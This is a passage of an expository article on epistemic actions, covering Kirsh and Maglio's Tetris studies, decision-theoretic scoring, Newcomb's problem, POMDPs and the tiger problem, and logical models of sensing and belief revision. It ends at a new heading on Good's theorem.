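# Epistemic actions: how agents choose to change their own beliefs and internal states

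## What an epistemic action is and how decision theory scores a choice

An epistemic action is one that an agent chooses in order to affect its own beliefs, reasoning or internal state. Examples include checking a map before a walk, redoing a sum, and taking a drug to dull a craving. A pragmatic action is one that an agent chooses in order to affect the world outside its mind, such as setting off on the walk or handing in the answer. Psychologists, philosophers, logicians and computer scientists study epistemic actions mostly separately and use the terms differently, but they are all interested in when an agent should work on its own state of mind before proceeding with the task.

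The term "epistemic action" comes from cognitive science. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, defined it as "a physical action whose primary function is to improve cognition". They counted an action as improving cognition if it reduced the amount to hold in memory, the number of steps of mental computation, or the chance of error. Their examples include leaving a key in a shoe as a reminder, partly sorting nuts and bolts before assembling something, and scouting unfamiliar ground before choosing where to camp. The definition covers only bodily movement, so it excludes silent thought.

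### The evidence from Tetris

Kirsh and Maglio drew their evidence from Tetris, a video game in which pieces of seven shapes fall one at a time down a screen ten squares wide. The player turns each piece or shifts it sideways to help fill a row. Full rows vanish, unfilled ones pile up, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. The game suits the question because time is short and every keystroke moves a piece either nearer to its final place or further from it. A player who cared only about position would think first and then make the fewest moves needed to place the piece.

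Kirsh and Maglio wrote a program, RoboTetris, that plays this way. It encodes the piece and the outline of the pile, picks a spot, plans the keystrokes and only then carries them out. On that model, a piece with four orientations should need 1.5 turns on average, because it is equally likely to need zero, one, two or three. The human players turned their pieces more than that. They sometimes started turning a piece within 100 milliseconds, before it had fully come into view.

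Speed is part of Kirsh and Maglio's explanation. A player can turn a piece 90 degrees on the screen in as little as 100 milliseconds, while they estimated that the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds in the head. The estimate rests on a pilot with three players, who saw two pieces side by side and pressed a button to show whether the pieces matched or were mirror images. It may be too high, because the pilot timed the whole response, from seeing the pieces to pressing the button. The plotted times run only from about 600 to 1,300 milliseconds, including those for pieces that needed no turning, so the mental turn alone may take a few hundred milliseconds. Kirsh and Maglio also allowed 200 milliseconds for choosing the key, so the keyboard's advantage could be slim.

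Their evidence about the top of the screen is stronger. At medium speed a piece takes around half a second to emerge, and turning it early reveals its hidden squares 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Some half-visible pieces could be any of several shapes, but different shapes enter in different columns, so the column sometimes identifies the piece. Players turned a piece more often when neither its outline nor its column identified it. When the column alone was enough to identify it, they turned it no more often than an unambiguous piece. In interviews, no player reported noticing that the columns differ. Players can't sensibly turn a piece towards its final orientation before they know what it is, so they probably turned the ambiguous pieces to get information.

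In about 1% of drops, the player first moved the piece to the side wall and back, apparently to count the columns. This rarer habit is even harder to explain as progress towards a goal. Drops after this check began 19 or 20 squares above the landing place on average, compared with 13 to 16 for ordinary drops. The column is harder to judge by eye in a longer drop, so players tended to check when it was most useful.

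Whether better players do more of this is disputed. In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* (1996), Maglio and Kirsh followed two newcomers through about 20 hours of play each and counted the turns that were not on the shortest path to a piece's final position. They gave detailed results for only one player. The share of his pieces with extra turns rose from 4% when he was a beginner to 5% and then 7%, even though he kept getting faster. The extra turns clustered early in a piece's fall, before he would normally have settled on an orientation, which fits the idea that they helped him decide. However, these percentages are small and come from a single player.

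A laboratory test gives the idea some support. In *On the Potential of Epistemic Actions for Self-Cueing*, Maglio and Wenger (2002) asked 29 students to judge whether a piece would fit a board. The students answered faster after previewing the piece in two different orientations than after seeing it twice in the same one, by 70 milliseconds in one version of the task and 48 in the other. Maglio and Wenger left open whether players turn pieces to get this speedup, and whether it saves more time than the extra keystroke takes.

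The main contrary evidence comes from a much wider range of players. In *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011) recorded 173 games by 59 people who had entered two Tetris tournaments, and searched the logs for extra moves using five criteria of varying strictness. One criterion counted any piece that moved both left and right, and another counted any piece that went to a wall and then at most three squares back. Such moves almost disappeared among the best players. One man scored over a million points in a game of 1,281 pieces, at most six of which showed an extra turn. On the looser criteria, the frequency rose from beginners to moderate players before it fell. Destefano and colleagues estimate that Maglio and Kirsh's two players never got beyond the second-lowest of their five bands of skill. If so, both findings can be right, because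 people would rely on extra moves while they are learning and drop them later.

That reading is plausible, though the evidence for the rising half of the curve is weaker. A log of keystrokes cannot distinguish a player who moves a piece in order to think from one who has changed his mind about where to put it, and learners may simply change their minds more. Counting changes of mind as epistemic actions can only inflate the totals, so the low figures for experts stand. However, those figures leave out an important case, the early turn, which is the best-attested epistemic action but is impossible in the tournament version of the game because each piece is shown whole from the start. Destefano and colleagues argue that an early turn doesn't qualify as an epistemic action because it reveals what no amount of thinking could have supplied, whereas the 1994 definition concerns savings in mental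 computation. The definition's wording supports them, but Kirsh and Maglio's own examples include scouting for a campsite, which saves no computation either.

Expert Tetris players may also have shifted from manipulating pieces to looking at the screen for information. The 2018 Classic Tetris World Championship included a side event without the small window that shows the next piece. In *No Next Box, No Experts*, Berry (2023) compared 11 players across the main and side events and found that they cleared an average of 146 lines with the window and 8 without it. Berry calls using the window "epistemic sampling", because the player gets information without changing the world, and reserves "epistemic action" for moves that change something. The comparison covered one championship and had no controls, and Berry formed the hypothesis after watching it. Players who start at slower speeds have since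 done far better without the window, so the drop probably reflects the pace of championship play as much as the missing information.

Other critics object to the distinction itself. Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, argues that the two categories overlap so heavily that they may not be two types of action in the same sense, and that too broad a notion of epistemic action stops being useful. Kirsh and Maglio had already conceded the overlap, since a single keystroke can turn a piece the right way and help the player recognise it. The overlap matters little when modelling a choice, because an act's effects on the world and on the agent both count towards its value. It is a bigger problem when counting epistemic actions in a log. Loader's objection about breadth is harder to answer, and the only remedy is to divide epistemic actions into narrower categories.

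### Four kinds of epistemic action

Neth and Müller (2008), in *Thinking by Doing and Doing by Thinking*, classify actions by what they are meant to change. An action is "theoretical" if it aims at the agent's own mental state and "practical" if it aims at the environment. Turning a Tetris piece in the imagination is theoretical, while pressing the key to turn it is practical, even though the player does so to support a theoretical action, recognising the piece. They add that classifying an action requires first fixing a goal, because the same keystroke can help a student recognise a piece, get a high score and earn course credit for taking part in the experiment.

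If we define an epistemic action by its intended effect, the definition covers both imagining a Tetris piece turning and pressing a key to turn it, as well as many actions outside Tetris. People now use the term "epistemic action" for four different things.

*Gathering evidence* means obtaining an observation whose content the agent cannot be sure of in advance, as when a doctor orders a blood test or a player turns a half-hidden piece. What the agent ends up believing depends on how the world is. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) extends the term to language-model agents that fetch missing evidence, recast the evidence they have, or probe a system to see how it responds.

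*Reasoning further* brings in no new observation. The agent works out what its existing information implies, as in long multiplication, and a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from it. Turning a fully visible Tetris piece to save mental effort belongs here, even though the action is physical. Kirsh and Maglio noticed that the value of turning a piece half a second into its fall depends on what the player's mind is doing at that moment, whereas the expected gain from trying one more camera shop can be estimated from the spread of prices, without knowing how the shopper thinks.

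*Adopting a belief* means coming to hold it because of what holding it would achieve. For example, a patient might talk herself into confidence before an operation because she thinks confident patients recover faster. She has not gathered evidence or reasoned her way to that confidence. It is doubtful that people can do this at will, and Neth and Müller remark that forming a belief does not appear to be an action at all. The patient can still choose company and reading that make the belief likely to follow.

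*Modifying oneself*, or self-modification, is the most sweeping of the four. The agent changes its own policy (the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does), its utility function, its beliefs or its code. The drug that dulls a craving is a mild case, and a program that rewrites its own source code is a drastic one. Self-modification overlaps with adopting a belief, but an agent that changes its goals or policy leaves its later decisions to a successor that may want different things, which doesn't usually happen when an agent changes a single belief.

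Logicians use the term "epistemic action" differently, a clash that Neth and Müller also complain about. In dynamic epistemic logic, which studies how knowledge changes, an epistemic action is roughly any event that changes what agents know or believe, whoever causes it and for whatever reason. In the logic of *Endogenizing Epistemic Actions* (2017), such actions can change agents' information but not the basic facts about the world. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi (2008), in *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change*, likewise distinguish epistemic changes from "ontic" ones, which change the world itself, and treat both within one system. Turning a Tetris piece changes the board, so it would not be purely epistemic in this sense.

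Logicians would also count a public announcement as an epistemic action, so their usage is wider in this respect. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025), a paper on automated planning for several agents, distinguishes actions that alter the world from sensing actions, which refine an agent's own beliefs, and announcements, which influence the beliefs of others. An announcement made only to inform someone else is pragmatic under the definition given at the start, because the speaker is acting on the world outside its own mind. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, who devised puzzles in which the facts depend on what an agent believes, uses the similar term "epistemic act" more narrowly, to mean adopting a set of degrees of belief.

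### Scoring a bet

Decision theory can score all of these actions, and pragmatic ones too, by the same method. Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* describes the theory's aim as finding the act that best serves an agent's values, given how she sees the world. A small bet is enough to introduce the parts of the method.

Ann rolls a fair die under a cup and offers Ben a bet. If the die shows a six she pays him £4, and otherwise he pays her £1. Ben's *credence* in a proposition is his degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, and his credence in a six is 1/6. His *utility* for an outcome is a number that measures how much he values it. For stakes this small, pounds will do as the unit. (For large ones they would not, since most people would gain less from a second million than from the first.) The *expected utility* of an act is the average value of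 its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences:

EU(act) = sum over all states of: credence in the state × utility of the act's outcome in that state

Taking the bet scores 1/6 × 4 − 5/6 × 1, which comes to a loss of about 17p. Declining scores 0, so Ben should decline.

Now suppose that before Ben answers, Ann looks under the cup and tells him truthfully whether the number is even or odd. The two possible reports form an *evidence partition*, a set of possible observations of which exactly one will turn out true. Ann reports that the number is even. Under *conditionalization*, the standard rule for revising credences, an agent who learns E sets each new credence to the old credence given E.

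new credence in H = old credence in (H and E) ÷ old credence in E

Ben's old credence was 1/6 in "six and even" and 1/2 in "even", so his new credence in a six is 1/3. The bet now scores 1/3 × £4 − 2/3 × £1, or about 67p, so he should take it. Had the number been odd, his credence in a six would have fallen to zero and the bet would have scored −£1. The best act has changed because Ben's credence has changed, while the stakes and his tastes are the same. The *value of information* is the gain in expected utility from deciding after such a report instead of before it.

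Conditionalization is easy to misapply because E must be everything the agent has learned. Suppose Ann tells Ben that the number on a die is even, and Ben knows she speaks up only when it shows a two or a four. He then learns more than "the number is even", and his credence in a six should drop to zero.

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalization*, use decision theory to argue that Ben should follow this rule and no other. They score credences by *epistemic utility*, a measure of how close the credences are to the truth, and prove that under certain conditions conditionalization is the only updating rule that maximises expected epistemic utility. In the bet, Ben compares rules for responding to "even" and "odd" before he hears either, and given his present credences, he expects conditionalizing to bring him closest to the truth. The technique has since become a field of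 its own. Its practitioners keep the states of the world from ordinary decision theory, but replace possible actions with possible states of belief, and practical utility with closeness to the truth or some other purely epistemic value (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*).

### Newcomb's problem

Ben's decision to take the bet does not affect how the die landed, and it is not evidence of how it landed either. Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard example of a choice that is evidence about something it does not affect.

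A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that she would take that box alone. The predictor is correct for 99% of people who take only the opaque box and 99% of people who take both. Nobody will change the contents now.

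| | Opaque box holds the million | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges an act by what it indicates about the state of the world. She weights each outcome by her credence in the state given that she performs the act. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the million is there, so this act scores 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If she takes both boxes, the million is probably missing, so the act scores 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. Under this rule, she should take one box. With these sums, taking one box scores higher whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

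*Causal decision theory* judges an act by what it brings about. Her choice cannot change what is in the boxes, so for both acts she uses the same credence, *q*, that the million is there. Taking one box scores *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both scores *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is.

Supporters of taking both boxes can appeal to dominance, the norm against choosing an act when another has strictly greater utility in every state. In each column of the table, taking both boxes has greater utility than taking one. But dominance is safe only if the states do not depend on the act. Studying affects whether a student passes an exam, so she cannot conclude that she should not study just because she would prefer not to have studied whether she passes or fails. Both camps accept this but disagree about the kind of independence that dominance requires. Causal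 decision theorists require only that the choice has no causal influence on what is in the boxes. Evidential decision theorists also require that the choice not be evidence about the contents, and here it is very good evidence.

Evidential decision theorists also argue, more bluntly, that people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars and people who take both usually don't. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards a certain kind of person, and that someone facing an empty box gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind.

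Causal decision theorists have their own counter-example to evidential decision theory. Suppose that smoking were harmless, but that a single gene caused both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smoking would then be evidence of having the gene, so an evidential decision theorist would seem bound to abstain, even though abstaining wouldn't change anyone's genes. The usual defence is that a would-be smoker can already feel the craving, which is itself evidence of the gene, so the decision to smoke adds no further evidence. This defence works for agents who know their own motives, but it is less clear that it works for agents who don't.

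Both theories favor the same choice if the agent can act early enough. For example, suppose she could take a pill the day before the forecast that would make her the sort of person who takes only the opaque box, and the predictor would detect the change. Taking the pill, which is an epistemic action, would then both cause the million to be there and indicate that it is, so causal and evidential decision theorists would have equal reason to take it.

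## Writing an epistemic action into a model of the agent

When a Tetris player shifts a piece to the wall and back to check its column, the piece ends up in the column where it began. An ordinary planning program would discard this detour, because such programs search a graph whose nodes are physical states and whose links are actions, and a sequence that returns to its starting node only wastes time. Kirsh and Maglio therefore proposed that each node pair a physical state with an informational one. After the detour, the board is the same but the player knows the column, so she has reached a new node, and a planner can weigh the knowledge she gained against the time it took.

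The proposal does not specify what an informational state is. Probabilistic models record how confident the agent is in each possibility, while logical models record which possibilities it has not yet ruled out. Each kind of model can represent some epistemic actions that the other cannot.

### Belief states

The standard probabilistic model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which describes choice over time by an agent that cannot see the full state of the world. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, build it from six components:

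- *S*, the possible states of the world
- *A*, the actions the agent can take
- *T(s, a, s′)*, the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*
- *R(s, a)*, the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*
- *Ω*, the observations the agent might make
- *O(s′, a, o)*, the probability of observing *o* when action *a* has led to state *s′*

They divide the agent itself into two parts. A state estimator keeps the *belief state*, *b*, which is a probability distribution over *S*, and a policy maps the belief state to an action. When the agent takes action *a* and observes *o*, the state estimator computes a new credence for each state:

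b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [sum over s of T(s, a, s′) × b(s)] ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum in square brackets is the agent's credence in each state after the action, before it takes the observation into account. Multiplying by *O* gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the credences add up to 1. The agent is therefore predicting the effect of its action and then conditionalizing on the observation.

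One of their examples is an agent in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the agent would recognise, and the other three look alike. A move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise carries the agent the opposite way. If a wall blocks the movement, the agent stays where it is. At first the agent has a credence of one third in each of the three ordinary squares. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its credences in squares one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent moved to reach the goal, but each move also changed its beliefs about where it was.

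Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the belief state contains everything in the agent's history that bears on its choices. The agent can therefore treat the belief state as its own current state and plan over belief states as an ordinary planner plans over positions on a board. The value of a belief state is the value of the best action available there:

V(b) = the maximum over actions a of [sum over s of b(s) × R(s, a)] + γ × [sum over o of Pr(o | a, b) × V(b′)]

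Here *γ* is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards, and *b′* is the belief state that the agent would reach after *a* and *o*. The formula has no term for information. Kaelbling and colleagues write that sensing actions, such as reading a map or asking for directions, are "not explicitly distinguished" from any others. Reading a map differs from walking only in its entries in *T*, *R* and *O*. Its benefit enters through the last term, because an agent that knows where it is will choose better later.

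The shape of *V* explains why this is enough. A complete plan, which Kaelbling and colleagues call a policy tree, fixes a first action, a second action for each possible observation, and so on. With two states, a plan's expected value plotted against the agent's credence is a straight line. The agent can pick whichever plan is best at its present credence, so *V* is the upper edge of all these lines, and that edge sags in the middle, where the agent is least sure what to do. An observation can move the agent's credence up or down, but the average of the possible new credences is the present one. Because the curve sags, the average value at the new credences is at least as high as the value at the present one. In this model a free observation can therefore never lower expected utility, a special case of a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good.

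The first term in the formula appears to reward the agent merely for believing that it is in a good state. Kaelbling and colleagues reply that the state estimator uses a correct model of the world, so the agent's credences match the true probabilities and the reward it expects is the reward it will get on average. The reply fails if the agent can change its beliefs without using the state estimator.

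### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues also give the best-known small example of an agent accepting a penalty to get information. The agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which brings a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. In the original version, the agent cannot leave, and opening a door resets the game with the tiger placed at random.

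An agent that has one move left and no idea where the tiger is should listen, even though it can never use what it hears. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of (10 − 100) ÷ 2, or −45, while listening has a reward of −1. The example is more instructive if the agent can also leave for a reward of 0, and if the game ends when it opens a door or leaves.

If the agent's credence that the tiger is on the left is *p*, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*). This is positive only when *p* is above 10/11 (about 0.909). Reports for opposite sides cancel out, so the credence depends only on the difference between the number of reports for each side.

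| Lead of one side's reports | Credence that the tiger is on that side | Value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.68 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.40 |

Suppose the agent plans with *one-step lookahead*, which means it compares acting now with making one more observation and then acting. Acting now is worth 0, because the agent's best option is to leave. If it listens once, it reaches a credence of 0.85, at which opening is worth −6.5. It would therefore still leave, and would end up 1 point worse off for having listened, so it chooses not to listen.

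The agent could instead plan to listen twice, open a door if the reports agree, and leave if they don't. Both reports are correct with probability 0.85², or 0.7225, and both are wrong with probability 0.15², or 0.0225. The plan's expected value is 0.7225 × 10 − 0.0225 × 100 − 2 = 2.975, so the agent should not have left.

The first report has no value by itself because neither answer would change what the agent does next. It is valuable only because it makes the second report decisive. An agent that had already listened once, perhaps by accident, would calculate by the same one-step method that listening again was worth 3.975, and would therefore listen again. If the agent may listen as often as it likes, its best plan is to keep listening until one side is three reports ahead, which takes 4.2 listens on average and is worth about 5.16.

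The obvious solution is to look further ahead, but the number of plans grows very fast. With three actions and two possible observations, as in the original game, there are 3 one-step plans, 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. Most are useless. Kaelbling and colleagues found that only five of the two-step plans are ever best for some belief state, and much of their paper is about finding the useful plans without listing all the others. Even so, exact planning is practical only for small problems, so people who build larger systems often look for a shortcut.

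### Rewarding certainty directly

One shortcut is to reward the agent for being certain. A *ρ-POMDP* is a POMDP whose reward, ρ, can depend on the belief state. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (2016) treats the ordinary reward as a special case, in which ρ is the average of the rewards in each state, weighted by the agent's credences. Most versions use entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the agent is sure and highest when all the states seem equally likely. *Adaptive Information Belief Space Planning* (2022) uses a weighted sum of entropy and the ordinary reward, and *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (2023) similarly splits the reward into a part that depends on the state and a part that depends on the belief.

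*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) rewards an observation for the amount by which the agent expects it to reduce entropy:

information gain = entropy now − expected entropy after the observation

The agent receives this bonus on top of the observation's value for its later choices. Listening once in the tiger problem reduces entropy from 1 bit to 0.61, a gain of 0.39. If the designer sets the bonus at 3 points per bit, the gain is worth 1.17 points, slightly more than the penalty for listening. The bonus makes up for the short horizon of an agent with one-step lookahead, which will now listen and then choose to listen again.

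If someone locks both doors, listening can no longer affect anything the agent does, but the same bonus will still lead it to give up 1 point to listen. No weight on certainty is right for every problem, because a bit of information about the tiger's position can be very valuable or worthless. *Task-Directed Exploration in Continuous POMDPs for Robotic Manipulation of Articulated Objects* (2022) describes the usual weight as a setting that governs the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, and replaces overall uncertainty with a measure of the uncertainty that matters to the robot's task. This avoids much of the unnecessary information gathering, but the designer must work out in advance which uncertainty matters.

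A reward for low entropy also gives the agent a reason to simplify the world. A robot that is unsure whether a door is open can become sure by looking or by slamming it shut. It will slam the door if that takes less effort than looking and nothing else in the reward counts against it.

Rewarding certainty makes most sense when the agent's task is to gather knowledge, as it is for a team of robots surveying an area. *Multi-Robot Active Information Gathering with Periodic Communication* (2017) rewards such a team according to its joint belief state, and notes that other researchers have instead added actions that earn a reward for gathering information. For example, a surveying robot could be given the option of filing a report, with a reward if the report is true. Looking around would then be valuable because it improves a later choice, as in an ordinary POMDP, and the robot would gain nothing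 from being certain of something false.

Belief-dependent rewards also complicate the computation. Many planners estimate the value of a plan by simulating one possible state at a time, but a single state has no entropy. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, therefore simulate batches of states. Their planner accepts any ρ, and they prove that it approaches the best achievable value when ρ is continuous. In their experiments it did better than methods that look only at the immediate reward, so agents still need to plan ahead even when they are rewarded for gaining information.

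### Sensing actions in the situation calculus

The logical models have no credences. *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes* (Klassen, 2021) uses the situation calculus, a logical language for action and change that John McCarthy introduced in the 1960s. A *situation* is a history of actions. If a player moves a piece left and then right, her game is in a different situation from one in which she has done nothing, even if the boards are identical, so there is no reason for a planner to merge the two situations.

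Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque added knowledge to the language by linking each situation to others that the agent cannot rule out. The agent knows whatever is true in all the linked situations. Every action also has a yes-or-no sensing result, which is always yes for most actions. After an action, the agent keeps only the situations in which the action was possible and would have had the same result. In the tiger problem, an agent that peeps through a keyhole starts with two situations, one for each position of the tiger, and ends with one.

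In this account, an agent can never retract a conclusion, because whatever it knows is true. Steven Shapiro and colleagues therefore ranked the situations by plausibility and let the agent believe whatever holds in the most plausible ones that remain. Klassen illustrates this with a robot that believes it has just picked up a coffee cup from a table. When it senses that its hand is empty, it adopts the next most plausible explanation, that its grip failed. It then senses that the cup is not on the table and concludes that someone else took it. These changes of belief follow from the ranking, so nobody has to program them individually. Klassen proposes ranking situations by counting how many abnormal things each one contains.

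However, the agent's beliefs are still all-or-nothing. Listening at the tiger's door with 85% accuracy never eliminates either position, so an agent that opens a door only when it knows where the tiger is will never open one. Klassen explains that counting any claim with a credence above 0.9 as believed would violate the standard logics of belief, which require an agent that believes two claims to believe their conjunction. If the agent has a credence of 0.92 in each of two independent claims, its credence in their conjunction is about 0.85, so it would believe each claim but not the conjunction.

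### An event model for opening a box

Dynamic epistemic logic represents an action as a small structure, called an *event model*, that is separate from the agent's knowledge. Bolander and Andersen (2011) use event models for planning in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*. An event model lists the events that might occur when the agent acts. Each event has a precondition, which must hold for it to occur, and a postcondition, which it makes true. The model also links events that the agent could not tell apart as they happened.

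In the simplest example, an agent faces a closed box and does not know whether it is full (world 1) or empty (world 2). Opening the box is an action with two possible events. Event A has the precondition that the box is full, event B has the precondition that it is empty, and both have the postcondition that the box is open. The agent will see inside, so there is no link between A and B. To work out the action's effect, we pair each world with each event and keep the pairs in which the world meets the event's precondition.

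| Pair | Does the world meet the precondition? | Resulting world |
|---|---|---|
| World 1, event A | Yes | The box is open and full |
| World 1, event B | No | None |
| World 2, event A | No | None |
| World 2, event B | Yes | The box is open and empty |

The agent confuses two of the resulting worlds only if it could distinguish neither the original worlds nor the events. It could not tell world 1 from world 2, but it can tell A from B, so after opening the box it will know what is inside. To model opening the box in the dark, we add a link between A and B and change nothing else. The box still ends up open, but the agent does not learn what is inside. An event model keeps an action's physical effect separate from its effect on the agent. Kirsh and Maglio wanted the same separation in the nodes of a search.

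Both worlds stay in the planner's model because the agent does not know, while planning, which one it will find. Bolander and Andersen distinguish this plan-time uncertainty from run-time uncertainty, which persists while the agent acts. The distinction lets an agent make plans that rely on knowledge it does not have yet. If its goal is an empty box, it can plan to open the box and then empty it. Emptying removes the contents of a full open box and does nothing to an empty one, so the plan succeeds in both worlds.

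Bolander and Andersen define a *sensing action* as one that changes no facts and has exactly one possible event in each world. The preconditions of its events therefore form an evidence partition. Opening the box is not a sensing action because it changes whether the lid is open, although it gives the agent the same knowledge as an X-ray would.

A single agent reasoning about a finite list of basic facts has only finitely many distinct states of knowledge, so a program can search them all and determine whether a plan exists. With several agents, knowledge can nest without limit, as when one agent knows that a second knows that the first knows something. Bolander and Andersen prove that no program can settle every planning problem of this kind. Their model also has no penalties or probabilities, and any sequence of actions that reaches the goal counts as a solution. The two-listen plan in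 the tiger problem would not qualify because it sometimes opens the tiger's door, and the model has no way to represent that the risk was worth taking.

### Sensing the truth after believing something false

Event models have a problem when the agent starts with a false belief. Suppose the agent is convinced that the box is empty when it is full. When the agent opens the box, event A occurs, and A's precondition rules out the only world the agent considered possible. With no possible worlds left, the agent believes every statement, including contradictions, because in these logics an agent believes whatever is true in every world it considers possible. Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024), in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision*, say that most planning methods based on dynamic epistemic logic have this problem.

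A plausibility ranking solves this problem, as in the situation calculus, but Engesser and colleagues offer a simpler method. For each agent and each fact, they record whether the agent's belief is true and whether it is a "mere belief", one the agent is not currently checking by observation. This gives four possibilities: the agent is observing the fact, has a lucky belief about it, has a false belief about it or has no belief about it.

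One test of the scheme is a task that psychologists give to young children. Sally sees a marble in a basket and leaves the room, so her belief about the marble becomes a lucky one. Anne then moves the marble to a box, which makes Sally's belief false. If Sally peeps through the window, the model sets her condition to observing, regardless of what she believed beforehand.

Deciding whether a plan exists in this system has no higher computational complexity than in classical planning, where the agent knows everything relevant. Engesser and colleagues get this result by restricting what the agents can believe. Their agents can have beliefs about other agents' beliefs, but no deeper nesting is allowed. Beliefs have no degrees and never fade with time. The system also cannot represent a case where Anne sees Sally look away but has no idea what Sally believes. Agents can acquire new beliefs only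 through observation, so the system cannot represent a patient who talks herself into confidence.

### Revising a belief as something the agent does

Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, in *An Integrated Modal Approach to Rational Agents*, do make room for such a patient, at least formally. They treat changes of belief as actions that an agent performs, and give it three of them:

- *Expand* with a claim: discard every world in which the claim is false.
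- *Contract* by a claim: bring back some worlds in which the claim is false, so that the agent no longer believes it.
- *Revise* with a claim: contract by the claim's negation, then expand with the claim.

Suppose an agent believes the tiger is on the left. It can revise its beliefs with "the tiger is on the right" even though the tiger has not moved and the agent has heard nothing. The agent first brings back a world in which the tiger is on the right, then discards the worlds in which the tiger is on the left.

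Contraction is the difficult step because there are usually many worlds the agent could bring back. Van der Hoek and colleagues assume a selection function that picks which ones, and show that with a suitable function the three actions satisfy the postulates of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, the standard requirements for rational belief change. One of these is that an agent should not give up beliefs unnecessarily.

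They also distinguish the opportunity to change a belief from the ability to do so. An agent always has the opportunity, because the change happens entirely inside it. It has the ability to expand with a claim only if it does not already believe the opposite, since its beliefs would otherwise be contradictory. It has the ability to contract by a claim only if the claim is not part of its knowledge, which in this system means the fixed principles it started with. These limits are purely logical, but a human patient may be unable to believe in her recovery for reasons unrelated to consistency.

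In the same system, observing is an action that triggers a revision, and what the agent sees overrides what it has heard from others or assumed by default. The logic permits the agent to revise a belief because it has looked or for no reason at all. The system represents the agent's wishes, goals and commitments, but not its credences or the drawbacks of its actions, so the agent can't weigh revising a belief against leaving it alone.

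### Actions that bypass the evidence

Adding a revise action to a POMDP would supply the missing numbers, but they would be absurd if the modeller let the agent judge its options by the credences it had just given itself. In the tiger problem, an agent with a credence of 0.5 could use the action to make itself certain that the tiger is on the right. Opening the left-hand door would then have an expected reward of 10 by its new credences, although it was −45 by its old ones. The belief reward was harmless only because the state estimator was correct, and the revise action overrides the state estimator.

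To avoid the mistake, the modeller has to keep the probabilities used to score the action separate from the belief that the action installs. The installed belief can go into *S* as one more fact about the world. For the patient awaiting surgery, each state would combine her physical condition with her confidence. Spending the evening with cheerful friends would probably raise her confidence, and *T* would specify how confidence affects recovery. The modeller would then score the evening like any other action, using the credences she held beforehand. *T* must also reflect how she will behave once she is confident, such as by skipping her exercises. If an action rewrites the agent's policy or utility function, the model has to account for that change in every later choice.

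To represent an action that changes the agent's update rule, the modeller would also have to make that rule part of the state. For example, someone might train herself to give less weight to rumours, which would change how she responds to evidence without changing any of her current beliefs. None of the models above includes such an action. The POMDP's state estimator is fixed, and so are the rule for combining worlds with events, Shapiro's plausibility ranking, and the selection function that van der Hoek and colleagues use for contraction.

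Further reasoning has no value in these models because they treat it as already done. A POMDP agent applies the update formula instantly and without error, and agents in the standard logics already know every consequence of what they know, an idealisation that Klassen calls the problem of logical omniscience. To give reasoning any value, the modeller must represent the unfinished calculation as part of the agent's state and penalise each step. Kirsh and Maglio accordingly wanted planners to include a model of how the agent perceives, attends and reasons.

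## Deciding whether to gather information before acting

In a POMDP, a free observation never lowers an agent's expected utility. I. J. Good's *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) showed that the same holds for a much wider class of decisions. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts the puzzle's background. Ayer imagined betting on a racehorse with two estimates of its chances, one based only on its champion jockey and another based on the jockey and many other facts. He was attacking the theory that a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. Under that theory, both estimates are correct. Anyone would rather rely on the better-informed one when betting, but the theory doesn't explain why.

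Good's practical explanation was that an agent who gathers information before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one who chooses straight away, and usually better.

### Good's theorem in a horse race

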